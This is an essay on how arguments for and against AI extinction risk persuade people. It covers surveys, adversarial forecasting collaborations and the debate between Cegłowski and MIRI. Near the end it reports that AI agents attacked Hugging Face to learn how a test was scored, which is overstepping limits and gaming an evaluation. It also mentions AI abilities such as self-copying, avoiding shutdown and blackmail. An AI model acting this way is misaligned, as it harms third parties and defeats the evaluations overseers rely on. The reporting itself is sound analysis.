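The people who can out-argue Alexander have often spent their lives improving their arguments. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, has raised a similar worry about AI danger. A small, intelligent community has put years of work, some of it paid, into finding arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable community has worked as hard on the arguments against. There will therefore be more good arguments for danger than for safety, whether or not AI is dangerous.

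Suppose there are 60 good reasons to expect a catastrophe and 90 equally good reasons not to. Full-time researchers find 50 of the 60. Sceptics, who mostly lose interest after an afternoon, find 15 of the 90. A newcomer who listens fairly to everybody hears 50 reasons for expecting a catastrophe and 15 against, and notices that the researchers have practised answers to most of the 15. She will probably conclude that the danger is real, even though nobody has lied to her and the full set of reasons points the other way.

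This weakens the evidence Armstrong drew from the failure of counter-arguments, because critics who spend an afternoon on a problem will often fail even if there is something to find. It does not show that the case is wrong, since a hazard can be real even if a fire inspector was paid to look for it. The newcomer should give less weight to the number of reasons and examine the ones that matter most. Companies that sell AI have a lot of money at stake on the other side, but they can sell it without paying anyone to write a careful rebuttal of the extinction argument.

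Presentation also affects whether people believe a claim. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and found that people more often judged a statement true when the colour of the text made it easy to read. Psychologists call this ease of processing "fluency". Familiarity also increases fluency, so people are more willing to accept an idea merely because they have met it before.

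Relying on fluency can be reasonable, since people usually find a subject easy because they have experience of it. As the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) explains in *The Seductions of Clarity*, Reber and Christian Unkelbach showed in 2010 that fluency is a good guide when a person meets more true claims than false ones, and that it works better as the proportion of true claims rises. If 80 per cent of the claims a reader meets are true, and the true and false ones are repeated equally often, a claim that feels familiar has an 80 per cent chance of being true. On a website where 80 per cent of the claims are false, the chance would be only 20 per cent.

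Nguyen is more concerned with the feeling of having understood something. He suggests that people treat confusion as a signal to keep thinking and clarity as a signal that they have thought enough. They need such a signal because nobody has time to investigate everything fully. But a manipulator can imitate clarity, and he has an advantage over an honest explainer because he doesn't have to get anything right. Nguyen compares the result to a Potemkin village, where the fronts of the houses only need to be good enough that no one tries the doors. One of his examples is conspiracy theories, which make events easy to explain and give believers a reason to distrust anyone who disagrees. A believer in a flat Earth told CNN that life and the universe now felt "more manageable". Nguyen presents this account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more experiments.

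If he is right, people will tend to overrate a polished two-minute version of the case for AI danger and underrate a long version full of unfamiliar ideas, even if the long version is sounder. Both sides can also stop thinking too early, because a defender who puts every refusal down to bias, or a sceptic who decides that the whole thing is a religion, has an excuse to ignore the other side's arguments.

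### When the better argument wins

Yet argument sometimes spreads the truth very well. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, used two puzzles that most people get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The usual answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the other, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The usual answer is that there is no way to tell without knowing whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

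The researchers gave both puzzles to 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 groups of 11 to 25. Everyone first worked alone for about five minutes. Six of the groups then discussed the puzzles with their neighbours, while the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers. In the groups that talked, the right answer spread from neighbour to neighbour, starting in one group with 2 students out of 14 and in another with 3 out of 24. The students who were wrong had most often rated their confidence at 10 out of 10. In the silent groups, seeing other people's answers didn't speed up improvement. One of the groups that talked began with no right answers and still had none at the end.

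Claidière and colleagues then tested single written messages online, using the puzzle about Linda. The table combines results from three experiments and covers people who first gave the usual wrong answer.

| What they received | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| A complete argument | 50% |
| An incomplete argument | 22% |
| News that 45 of 50 earlier participants had given the right answer | 0% |
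| The experimenters' word for the right answer | 39% |
| The experimenters' word and a complete argument | 78% |

So these people gave more weight to reasons than to the majority view, and more to reasons and authority together than to either alone. In a further experiment with 423 people, each new participant read an argument written by someone who had been convinced by an earlier one. After eight rounds, the arguments were still as persuasive as at the start. Many writers had rebuilt the argument in their own words, sometimes more fully than the version they had read. It helped that the researchers passed on only complete, correct arguments. In ordinary life, people pass on garbled ones too.

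In the first row, 50 per cent of the people who started with the wrong answer still did not accept a proof that took two or three sentences. This matters to anyone who thinks that a good argument would have convinced them by now. The participants were paid 50 cents each and may not have tried very hard, but a busy professor who hears about AI at a party may not try very hard either.

Repetition can make up for some of this. Claidière and colleagues simulated a population in which each generation hears arguments from the one before. Ten per cent of people find the right argument unaided, and hearing it convinces half of the rest. If each person hears one argument, chosen at random, the share p who end up with the right argument settles where

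p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × p, which gives about 18 per cent.

If each person hears three arguments, the share rises to about half. So when people hear only one argument, most of them can still be wrong about something that anyone could prove to them.

These puzzles contain everything needed to check their answers, so a listener who understands the argument about Linda can see that it must be right. The basic case for AI danger mostly can't be checked this way, because it relies on forecasts. Someone can understand why companies might deploy an AI that seeks power and still have no way to tell today whether they will. Many arguments about AI contain both kinds of claim. Anyone who redid Zoellner's sum about doubling the odds could correct his slip, and his critics and supporters would have to agree on the answer, but they could not settle by calculation whether he had started from the right probability.

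The experiments therefore give good reason to expect discussion to remove errors of logic and arithmetic from the case, but much weaker reason to expect it to produce agreement on the probability of catastrophe. Claidière and colleagues caution that their participants may have had little commitment to their wrong answers, and that a puzzle about a bat may not be counter-intuitive in the same way as a scientific revolution. But they also point out that mathematicians promptly accepted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, though it disproved beliefs on which some of the most eminent had staked their careers. That example is less relevant to AI risk because Gödel had a proof.

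### Judging an argument by its outward signs

Listeners who don't trust their own judgement of an argument can look instead at the people making it. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski recommended this in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk attacking the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same title. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending the talk this June.

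Cegłowski says that scenarios about AI give him the same feeling as a radio show about the paranormal that he used to listen to while driving home through the forests of Vermont. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learnt that he was very easy to persuade, and was delighted to come across Alexander's essay.

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their case seems unanswerable. A listener who takes what Cegłowski calls the inside view weighs the case on its merits and joins them. A listener who takes the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the creepy way they speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult. Cegłowski finds similar signs among people who worry about AI. He says they multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities,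 expect a godlike being and perhaps immortality, insist that everyone must act now, need money, and admire one another for outlandish ideas. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it is fun to think about and nobody could test it with the technology of the time.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) agrees that looking like a crank is evidence against someone, but holds that a good argument "screens off" that evidence. A shopper may use a melon's colour to guess whether it is ripe, but once she has tasted it, she no longer needs the colour. Similarly, a listener who has heard one odd-looking person argue badly for UFOs and another argue well for advanced AI no longer needs to compare their appearance.

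An argument's persuasiveness is evidence that it is true only if the listener can tell good arguments from bad ones. Alexander cannot do this for ancient history, so he is right to rely on other signs there. MIRI and Cegłowski therefore disagree partly about how well an ordinary listener can judge the case for AI danger. Cegłowski also gives eleven objections on the merits. One is that even someone as brilliant as Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier. MIRI answers that an AI would be dealing with people, whom it could persuade, hire or blackmail. Cegłowski's objections also depend on his own judgement. If that judgement is too unreliable to trust when he finds the scenarios gripping, he needs a reason to trust it more when he finds them silly.

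MIRI also asks whether an objection works better against false claims than against true ones. Mocking a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 5 would work just as well if he said 4, whereas showing that his claim implies 0 = 1 works only if he is wrong. MIRI thinks the outside view resembles the mockery. If the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people could have dismissed him because almost nobody who says such a thing is right.

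They would have been right to doubt him at first. If one in a thousand people who make such a claim can do what they say, it is sensible to give him a one-in-a-thousand chance before looking at any wheat. But they would be wrong to refuse to look at the harvest and keep that estimate.

By MIRI's test, three of Cegłowski's signs barely distinguish a true alarm from a false one, because people who had discovered a real threat to humanity would also say that the stakes were enormous, that time was short and that they needed money. Admiration for outlandish ideas is more worrying, because a group that rewards strangeness will drift towards strange conclusions whether or not they are true. MIRI replied that the more carefully reasoned ideas were attracting more of the researchers. It conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". That problem has partly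 eased since 2016, because people can now look for unintended goals in working systems.

### Reasoning that could support anything

In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed judging a style of argument by how hard it is to abuse, which he calls its galaxy brain resistance. *Galaxy brain resistance*, a LessWrong post about his essay, quotes him as saying that a style has little of this resistance if people can use it to argue for whatever they had already decided for other reasons. He compares the idea to falsifiability in science, since arguments that could justify anything don't support any particular conclusion. The crank histories had the same fault, because one style of reasoning gave Alexander four explanations of the same flood.

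In the AI debate, the weakest reasoning by this standard often comes after the basic case for danger, when people argue about how to respond. Cegłowski complains that people who expect a superintelligence to take over the world use this to justify trying to take over first. Someone else could cite the same stakes to argue that nobody should build a superintelligence. Because "so much is at stake that my plan is worth the risk" can support either plan, it deserves little weight. This doesn't show that the stakes are small. The sceptics' argument that "people have always predicted the end of the world" is equally flexible, since they could make it whether the danger was real or imaginary.

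Buterin's defences are to keep some moral principles that no clever reasoning may override, and to avoid incentives that would distort one's thinking. He advises people who want to make AI safer not to work for a company that is speeding up progress towards fully autonomous AI. An employee's salary there would give her a reason to conclude that her work does more good than harm, and she would probably find an argument for it.

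An argument is also harder to abuse when its proponents state in advance what would change their minds. MIRI ended its reply with five propositions and said it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it stopped believing any of them. One was that there are strong economic incentives to create autonomous agents that roughly maximise whatever objective people give them. Grace later challenged the basic case on a similar point.

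### Rejecting a premise because the conclusion is incredible

A listener who can't find the flaw in an argument may still be sure that there is one. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered people who argued that nobody can know there is an external world by holding up his hand. He was more certain that he had a hand than he was of any premise in their argument, so he concluded that one of the premises was false. Philosophers call this move the Moorean shift. *One Man’s Modus Ponens*, an online essay about it, sets the two ways of reasoning side by side:

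- If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The premises are true. So the conclusion is true.
- If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The conclusion is false. So at least one premise is false.

Logic does not settle whether to accept a valid argument's conclusion or reject one of its premises. That depends on whether a person has better grounds for the premises or for denying the conclusion. Moore had excellent grounds for denying the sceptic's conclusion, since he could see his hand. A schoolboy who reads a proof that 1 = 2 is also right to reject it before he spots the division by zero.

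An incredible conclusion can still be true. Einstein objected to quantum mechanics because it implied what he called spooky action at a distance, but decades later experiments confirmed the prediction. *One Man's Modus Ponens* also warns that rejecting an argument because its conclusion seems incredible can become a licence for fanaticism. It cites the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who compares a Christian's faith in the resurrection to an innocent man's memory that he did not commit a crime, when all the public evidence points to his guilt. The man may reasonably trust his memory. But if faith counts in the same way, a believer in a literal six-day creation can dismiss all of geology as misleading. Someone certain of AI doom could likewise dismiss every reassuring result.

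A sceptic about AI danger has less solid evidence than Moore had for his hand, because no one can yet observe the year 2070. The sceptic can point out that people have often predicted catastrophe and that humanity is still here, which is a reason to start with a low credence. But this record counts more against the claim that AI will certainly kill everyone than against the claim that there is a one in twenty chance it will, and many people who argue that AI is dangerous claim only the latter.

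Suppose a sceptic starts at 1 per cent, then reads Carlsmith's six premises and agrees with every probability. They multiply to about 5 per cent, and a conclusion can't be less likely than the combined premises that imply it, so he has to raise his 1 per cent or lower some of the probabilities he accepted. If he prefers the Moorean shift and keeps his 1 per cent, he could cut both of Carlsmith's 40 per cent figures to 18, which would bring the product down to about 1 per cent. But one of those figures is for the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. He would then have to be 82 per cent confident that this premise is false, even assuming that people can build powerful AI and badly want to. If he isn't that confident, his 1 per cent was too low.

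## What happened when sceptics were given the arguments

Researchers have presented the case for AI danger to people in formats ranging from a few lines of text to eight weeks of work. Their results can replace some of the invented persuasion rates used so far, but they supply only half of a likelihood ratio. The full ratio compares how often people would be persuaded if the danger were real with how often they would be persuaded if it weren't, and researchers can measure only the rate for whichever case is true.

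### A few lines of text

Grace and Nathan Young wrote ten short arguments for AI danger and tested them on the American public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

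One argument closely followed the basic case. Another was that people dominate other animals because they think and cooperate better, so an AI that did both better than people would dominate people. A third was that AI would put other dangerous technologies into more hands. The list that AI Impacts published gives short counterarguments after each one. One counterargument to the version of the basic case, for example, is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which have not wiped anybody out.

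Of the 40 participants who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split that uneven among the 28 who changed their estimates would happen about one time in 80. Many of those who lowered their estimates had also said they found the argument fairly compelling. This confused Grace and Young until they removed the counterarguments, after which estimates rose overall. In the largest poll, which included no counterarguments, 20 per cent of people raised their estimates and 15 per cent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. By the same calculation, a split at least that uneven would happen roughly one time in 13.

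On their own, the short arguments had almost no effect, whereas the tax credit in Fernbach's experiment backfired. A sentence or two of objection was enough to outweigh the arguments. The polls can't settle whether this happened because the arguments are weak, as a sceptic could say, or because the objections came last and nobody answered them, as a defender could say. One reader suggested adding a reply to each objection to see whether the effect disappeared.

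As a control, they also included an "argument" for AI danger that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It ranked third from bottom at raising people's estimates, about where it should have been, but third from top for being compelling. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut his estimate from 26 per cent to zero. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice, so some of the changes were not changes of mind. Grace calls the project "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors.

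The argument from expert opinion did worst. It gave 5 per cent as an example of what experts believe, but the participants' initial estimates had an average of 24 per cent and a median of 11. Someone who starts at 24 has a good reason to lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5, and one commenter made roughly this point. The same sentence might have raised the estimate of someone who started at 1 per cent.

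The arguments that raised estimates most were about people misusing AI, dangerous tools and change too fast to control. The version of the basic case that was tested ranked below them. An organiser with two minutes to alarm the public would therefore do better to use one of the other arguments, which is a reason not to treat a short pitch's success as support for the basic case.

### An hour at Harvard

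In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as that AI trained on human writing might find human values easier to understand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

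Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and the median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. The results depended heavily on how familiar people said they already were with the subject.

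| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

(The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about it.)

An hour with an able advocate therefore changed estimates much more than a few lines of text did, at least among newcomers. But few of these listeners were sceptics in the usual sense. Before Soares spoke, 57 per cent of them put the danger at 40 per cent or more, whereas the median AI researcher who answered a similar question in 2023 said 5 per cent. The listeners had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. There was no control group, so nobody knows how much of the change came from answering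 twice or from feeling obliged to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the matched answers exaggerate its effect.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. The ratio compares how probable that split is if each person had a 29 in 35 chance of raising their estimate with how probable it is if the chances were even. Among the newcomers, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. With even chances, that would happen one time in 2⁹, or 512, so the ratio is 512 to 1. These ratios are good evidence that something about the evening raised people's estimates. They are not evidence about AI itself, because an equally good hour on an imaginary danger might have produced the same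 figures.

The smaller rise among people who knew the subject is roughly what one would hope for. If someone has already heard an argument, a second hearing should move her only as far as it contains something new. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better placed to appreciate the objections Kestin raised. They may be right, but only two experts went down, which is too few to support the explanation.

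### Experts who had not heard of it

The failure-to-convince argument assumes that capable people considered the case properly before they rejected it. Many AI professionals have probably not had the chance to do so. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and asked how well they knew various ideas. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The last step of the basic case relies on instrumental convergence, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. A third said the same about the AI alignment problem, which is how to give AI the right goals.

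The least concerned respondents in Field's survey were also the least familiar with the concepts behind arguments for AI danger. Field takes this to suggest that people who want to communicate the danger should start by explaining the concepts. It could equally mean that people who are already worried read more about it. The survey also tested whether respondents knew the terms, and an engineer can understand that power helps with most goals without knowing the name for that idea. At Harvard, prior familiarity made no significant difference to how dangerous people thought AI was before the talk.

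Of these professionals, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. About a third thought that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Field's survey had a response rate of only 10 per cent, so people who cared about the question, on either side, may have been more likely to answer.

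The survey weakens one popular use of the failure-to-convince argument, which is to point to the AI researchers who aren't worried. If many of them haven't encountered the argument for AI danger, their lack of worry is weak evidence against it, much like the rejection of a short pitch. But the survey gives no reason to think that they would be convinced if they spent a month studying the argument. To find that out, somebody would have to get sceptics to study it for that long.

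### Four months of argument, then eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, has twice given sceptics the arguments. The first time was a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists in various threats to humanity and superforecasters, people selected for their accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, and discussed them for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

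In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a group of eleven sceptics and a group of eleven people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the Institute found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

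For eight weeks, the sceptics and concerned experts read background material, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned expert 31. This is as close as anyone has come to giving long arguments the hearing their defenders say they need.

At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned expert gave it 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20. In points, nearly all the movement was on the concerned side. In odds, the two are less far apart:

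(1 : 999) × 1.2 = 1.2 : 999, which is a credence of 0.12 per cent.

(1 : 3) × 0.75 = 0.75 : 3, which is a credence of 20 per cent.

The sceptics would have had to multiply their odds by about 250 to get from 0.10 per cent to 20 per cent. Someone who thinks the arguments justify multiplying the odds by ten, which is a lot for arguments about the future, should expect them to end at about 1 per cent.

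Many participants did not credit arguments made during the project with even these small changes in their estimates. Of the six concerned experts who lowered theirs, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4.

The project defined catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, there were fewer than a million people or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year. A future in which machines hold all the power and billions of people live comfortably under them would not count, though it would under Carlsmith's sixth premise. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put extinction at perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Part of the gap between 0.12 per cent and the higher figures elsewhere in this debate therefore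 comes from differences in the question asked, although both groups in the project answered the same one.

People who take part in adversarial collaborations don't often change sides. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had been through one whether anybody's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent described some change, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent said, in effect, "it's complicated". Those scholars were mostly defending their own theories, unlike the superforecasters. Still, if a third of such projects produce a reported change of any size, one that produced very little is not extraordinary.

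### Whether they understood each other

The two groups argued for weeks without converging. The Institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the cause, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys.

One reader pointed out an exception in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post. He wrote that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. The omission matters because catastrophe looks more likely when you list the steps needed for safety than when you list the steps needed for catastrophe. The sceptics may have understood every argument on the concerned side and still not seen why that group's estimate of the risk was so high.

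The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 there would be AI better than people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned expert gave 88 per cent. So they largely agreed on the first step of the basic case, at least in a modest version. According to the Institute, they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

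The two groups disagreed widely about timing. The median concerned expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. They nearly agreed about the chance of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, with a median of 40 per cent among the concerned experts and 30 per cent among the sceptics. These disasters included AI wiping people out by any route, halving the population, or leaving people with very low well-being. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, highlighted the sceptics' answer in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) as one of many thought-provoking conclusions from the Institute's work.

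This agreement is easy to overstate. If the sceptics' 30 per cent were spread evenly over the thousand years, a little over 2 per cent would fall before 2100, which is still about nineteen times their forecast for existential catastrophe. Some of the difference comes from the wider range of disasters, and some from the sceptics' belief that the first decades are safer than the later ones. Forecasts about the year 3000 are also not worth much, as many participants said themselves. But the answers do show that most of these sceptics thought the danger was real and probably centuries away, and several called a 1 per cent risk high.

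### The best question they could find

The participants also looked for cruxes. The Institute wanted questions that would have answers by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about a twentieth.

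The figure is an average over both possible answers. The Institute gives an example of how a good crux works for each side, with numbers that obey the rule of conservation of expected evidence. A concerned expert starts at 25 per cent and thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, she will go down to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, up to 29.7:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25 per cent.

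A sceptic starts at 1 per cent and gives some other event the same 20 per cent chance. If it happens, he will go up to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't, down to 0.41:

0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1 per cent.

At least half of the participants in each group found a question whose answer would be worth 5 to 10 per cent as much to them as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. These questions were seldom the same, though. The concerned experts cared most about whether researchers would make progress in giving AI the right goals, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that seized power in harmful ways. So even when two people each had a good question, a single answer might not settle their disagreement.

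There is reason to expect that even the best crux would resolve little of the disagreement. As the Institute points out, if people knew of a single question that would probably bring them together, they would already disagree less. A sceptic who expected to be convinced by 2030 would have to raise his estimate of the danger now, because his current estimate should already reflect how he expects to change his mind.

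Another good crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Institute thinks this is probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information. That may be sensible, but it means that participants' opinions are not independent. If eleven sceptics each keep their view partly because the other ten have kept theirs, they are weaker evidence than eleven independent opinions would be.

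### Arguments with many steps

The Institute attributed part of the remaining disagreement to differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. The concerned experts were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for predicting the future.

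A commenter on the Institute's post asked whether the concerned experts trust long arguments in general or only about AI. Trusting them in general may be an honest mistake, but trusting them only about AI looks like special pleading. The Institute also wanted to know, and suggested studying whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately than others.

Another commenter thought the difference might come from which side a person is on rather than from taste. Nobody has ever built AI that surpasses people at everything, and no technology has ever killed everyone. A sceptic can simply point to this record, while someone who expects it to end has to explain why, which takes a longer argument. That seems right, and any true prediction of something unprecedented would have the same problem, but this does not make the prediction of AI danger any more likely.

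### David Mathers's inference

David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament but not in the later project, accepted this explanation and drew a harsher conclusion from the result. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Long, complicated arguments about how the future will go are usually wrong.
2. The concerned group's high estimates rest on an argument of this kind.
3. Careful people with good forecasting records and no particular reason to be biased spent many hours on it and came away with a very different view of its strength.
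4. If it were good enough to overcome the presumption in the first line, it would have moved such people a good deal closer to its defenders' view.
5. So it is probably not good enough, and the concerned group's estimates are poorly justified.

Mathers claims that people who put the danger at 20 per cent because of this argument are not justified in doing so. He would have thought differently if the sceptics had raised their estimates to 1 or 2 per cent, even though that is still far below 20. He doesn't conclude that the danger is about one in a thousand, and he says the case for trusting the superforecasters' own number is not all that strong.

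Mathers also thinks the concerned experts have more motive than the sceptics to believe what they do. If the experts are right, they are among the most important people in history, and apocalyptic stories have always given people a sense of meaning. A superforecaster who decided that the risk was 2 per cent after all would lose almost nothing. This difference is the best answer to the objection that the inference works in both directions. The sceptics also spent eight weeks failing to persuade capable people that the risk was tiny, since the concerned experts finished at 20 per cent. Mathers can reply that the experts had more reason to resist. But superforecasters have a motive to resist too, because warning that machines may end the world could damage their reputation for sobriety.

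The third line drew the most criticism. One commenter pointed out that the Institute had selected these sceptics because they disagreed, and that failing to convince them is very different from failing to convince superforecasters chosen at random. Mathers admitted he had overstated the point. One of the two sceptics who were not superforecasters agreed about the selection but thought the result was still informative. The sceptics started low, as the Institute intended, but did not then rise by a few points, as they might have if a closer look had exposed holes in their early thinking.

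Mathers then turned to the earlier tournament, whose organisers had not picked superforecasters for their views on AI. Those superforecasters had not changed their views either. Critics said this was because they had spent too little time on AI and met the wrong experts. Mathers replied that some of the more sceptical ones had more time and different experts in the second project, and still did not change their views. He inferred that the less sceptical half would not have done so either. He added that the two groups' starting points were not so different, with medians of about 0.3 per cent in the tournament and 0.1 per cent in the later group.

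This answers the complaint about selection fairly well, but it adds less evidence than it seems to. The sceptics of 2023 had already taken part in the tournament, so they had weighed some of the arguments before. A person who has absorbed an argument should not change her estimate when she hears it again, whether the argument is good or bad. Scott Alexander wrote on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he had lowered his estimate the first time superforecasters got this result and would not keep lowering it. He was right to treat a repeat with overlapping participants this way. The second project was useful mainly for ruling out explanations of the first project's result, such as lack of effort.

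One commenter also pointed out that the superforecasters' records come from geopolitical questions that usually resolve within months, and said that several of the concerned experts had records as good or better. Mathers agreed that forecasting AI over a century is a different task, but said he was relying less on the superforecasters' accuracy than on their being careful, rational and willing to spend the hours. He allowed that his inference would be weaker if judging the argument took technical knowledge they lacked.

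The fourth line, how likely the sceptics were to move if the case is sound, matters most. If a sound case would have moved them to 1 or 2 per cent about half the time, and an unsound one seldom would have, their failure to move deserves about as much weight as the friend's refusal after the long hearing, which lowered an onlooker's estimate from 10 per cent to 6. If no theoretical argument would have moved them, sound or not, their failure to move deserves very little weight. According to the Institute, the sceptics typically did not find theoretical arguments for AI risk persuasive and doubted the usefulness of multi-step reasoning about the future in general. This makes them poor judges of whether such arguments are good, much as Alexander's gullibility made him a poor judge of ancient history.

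Mathers's inference therefore gives a believer at 20 per cent good reason to ask what supports her figure apart from the argument, and to lower it somewhat if nothing does. It gives an onlooker at 3 per cent much less reason to change. Mathers says he is moved more by a simple thought than by anything complicated: if people create a new class of agents more powerful than themselves, those agents may end up in control. This argument is short enough to have satisfied Zoellner. Mathers calls it a kind of base rate argument, drawn from the history of empires, and admits that the analogy is weak because people get to design the agents.

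### What demonstrations have added

Theoretical arguments did not persuade the sceptics, but they told the Institute that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, because these would confirm what had only been argued. This is a reasonable position, and it implies that their views should shift as such evidence comes in. AI has changed a great deal since May 2023.

A follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups in the 2022 tournament had badly underestimated short-term AI progress, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. Kestin and Soares mention that AI also reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters in 2021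 had predicted.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which counts against the third line of Mathers's argument. The reason to defer to them about AI was that they forecast well, and on the AI questions that have been settled they did not. This evidence is limited, because events given a 10 per cent chance do happen, and several benchmarks passed early may amount to one surprise, since faster progress in general would bring them all forward. The underestimates also cast doubt on the forecast of 2450. They cast less doubt on the 0.12 per cent estimate, because the sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and the Institute found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group. They also don't show that the concerned experts had the right theory of what such AI would do, and the specialists in the tournament had underestimated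 progress too.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is closer to what the sceptics asked for. It bears on the second and third steps of the basic case, because the agents pursued an aim over many actions, in ways their makers had not wanted. It also gives some support to instrumental convergence, since METR thought the agents attacked the company mainly to find out how a test was scored.

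The attack has little bearing on the rest of the last step. It is not evidence that AI can far surpass people at everything, that it could kill everyone, or that society would fail to respond. Those are three of the four matters that divided the groups. A sceptic who already expected badly supervised agents to break rules, but not to endanger humanity, can say he would have predicted something like it, though he would be more convincing if he had written the prediction down.

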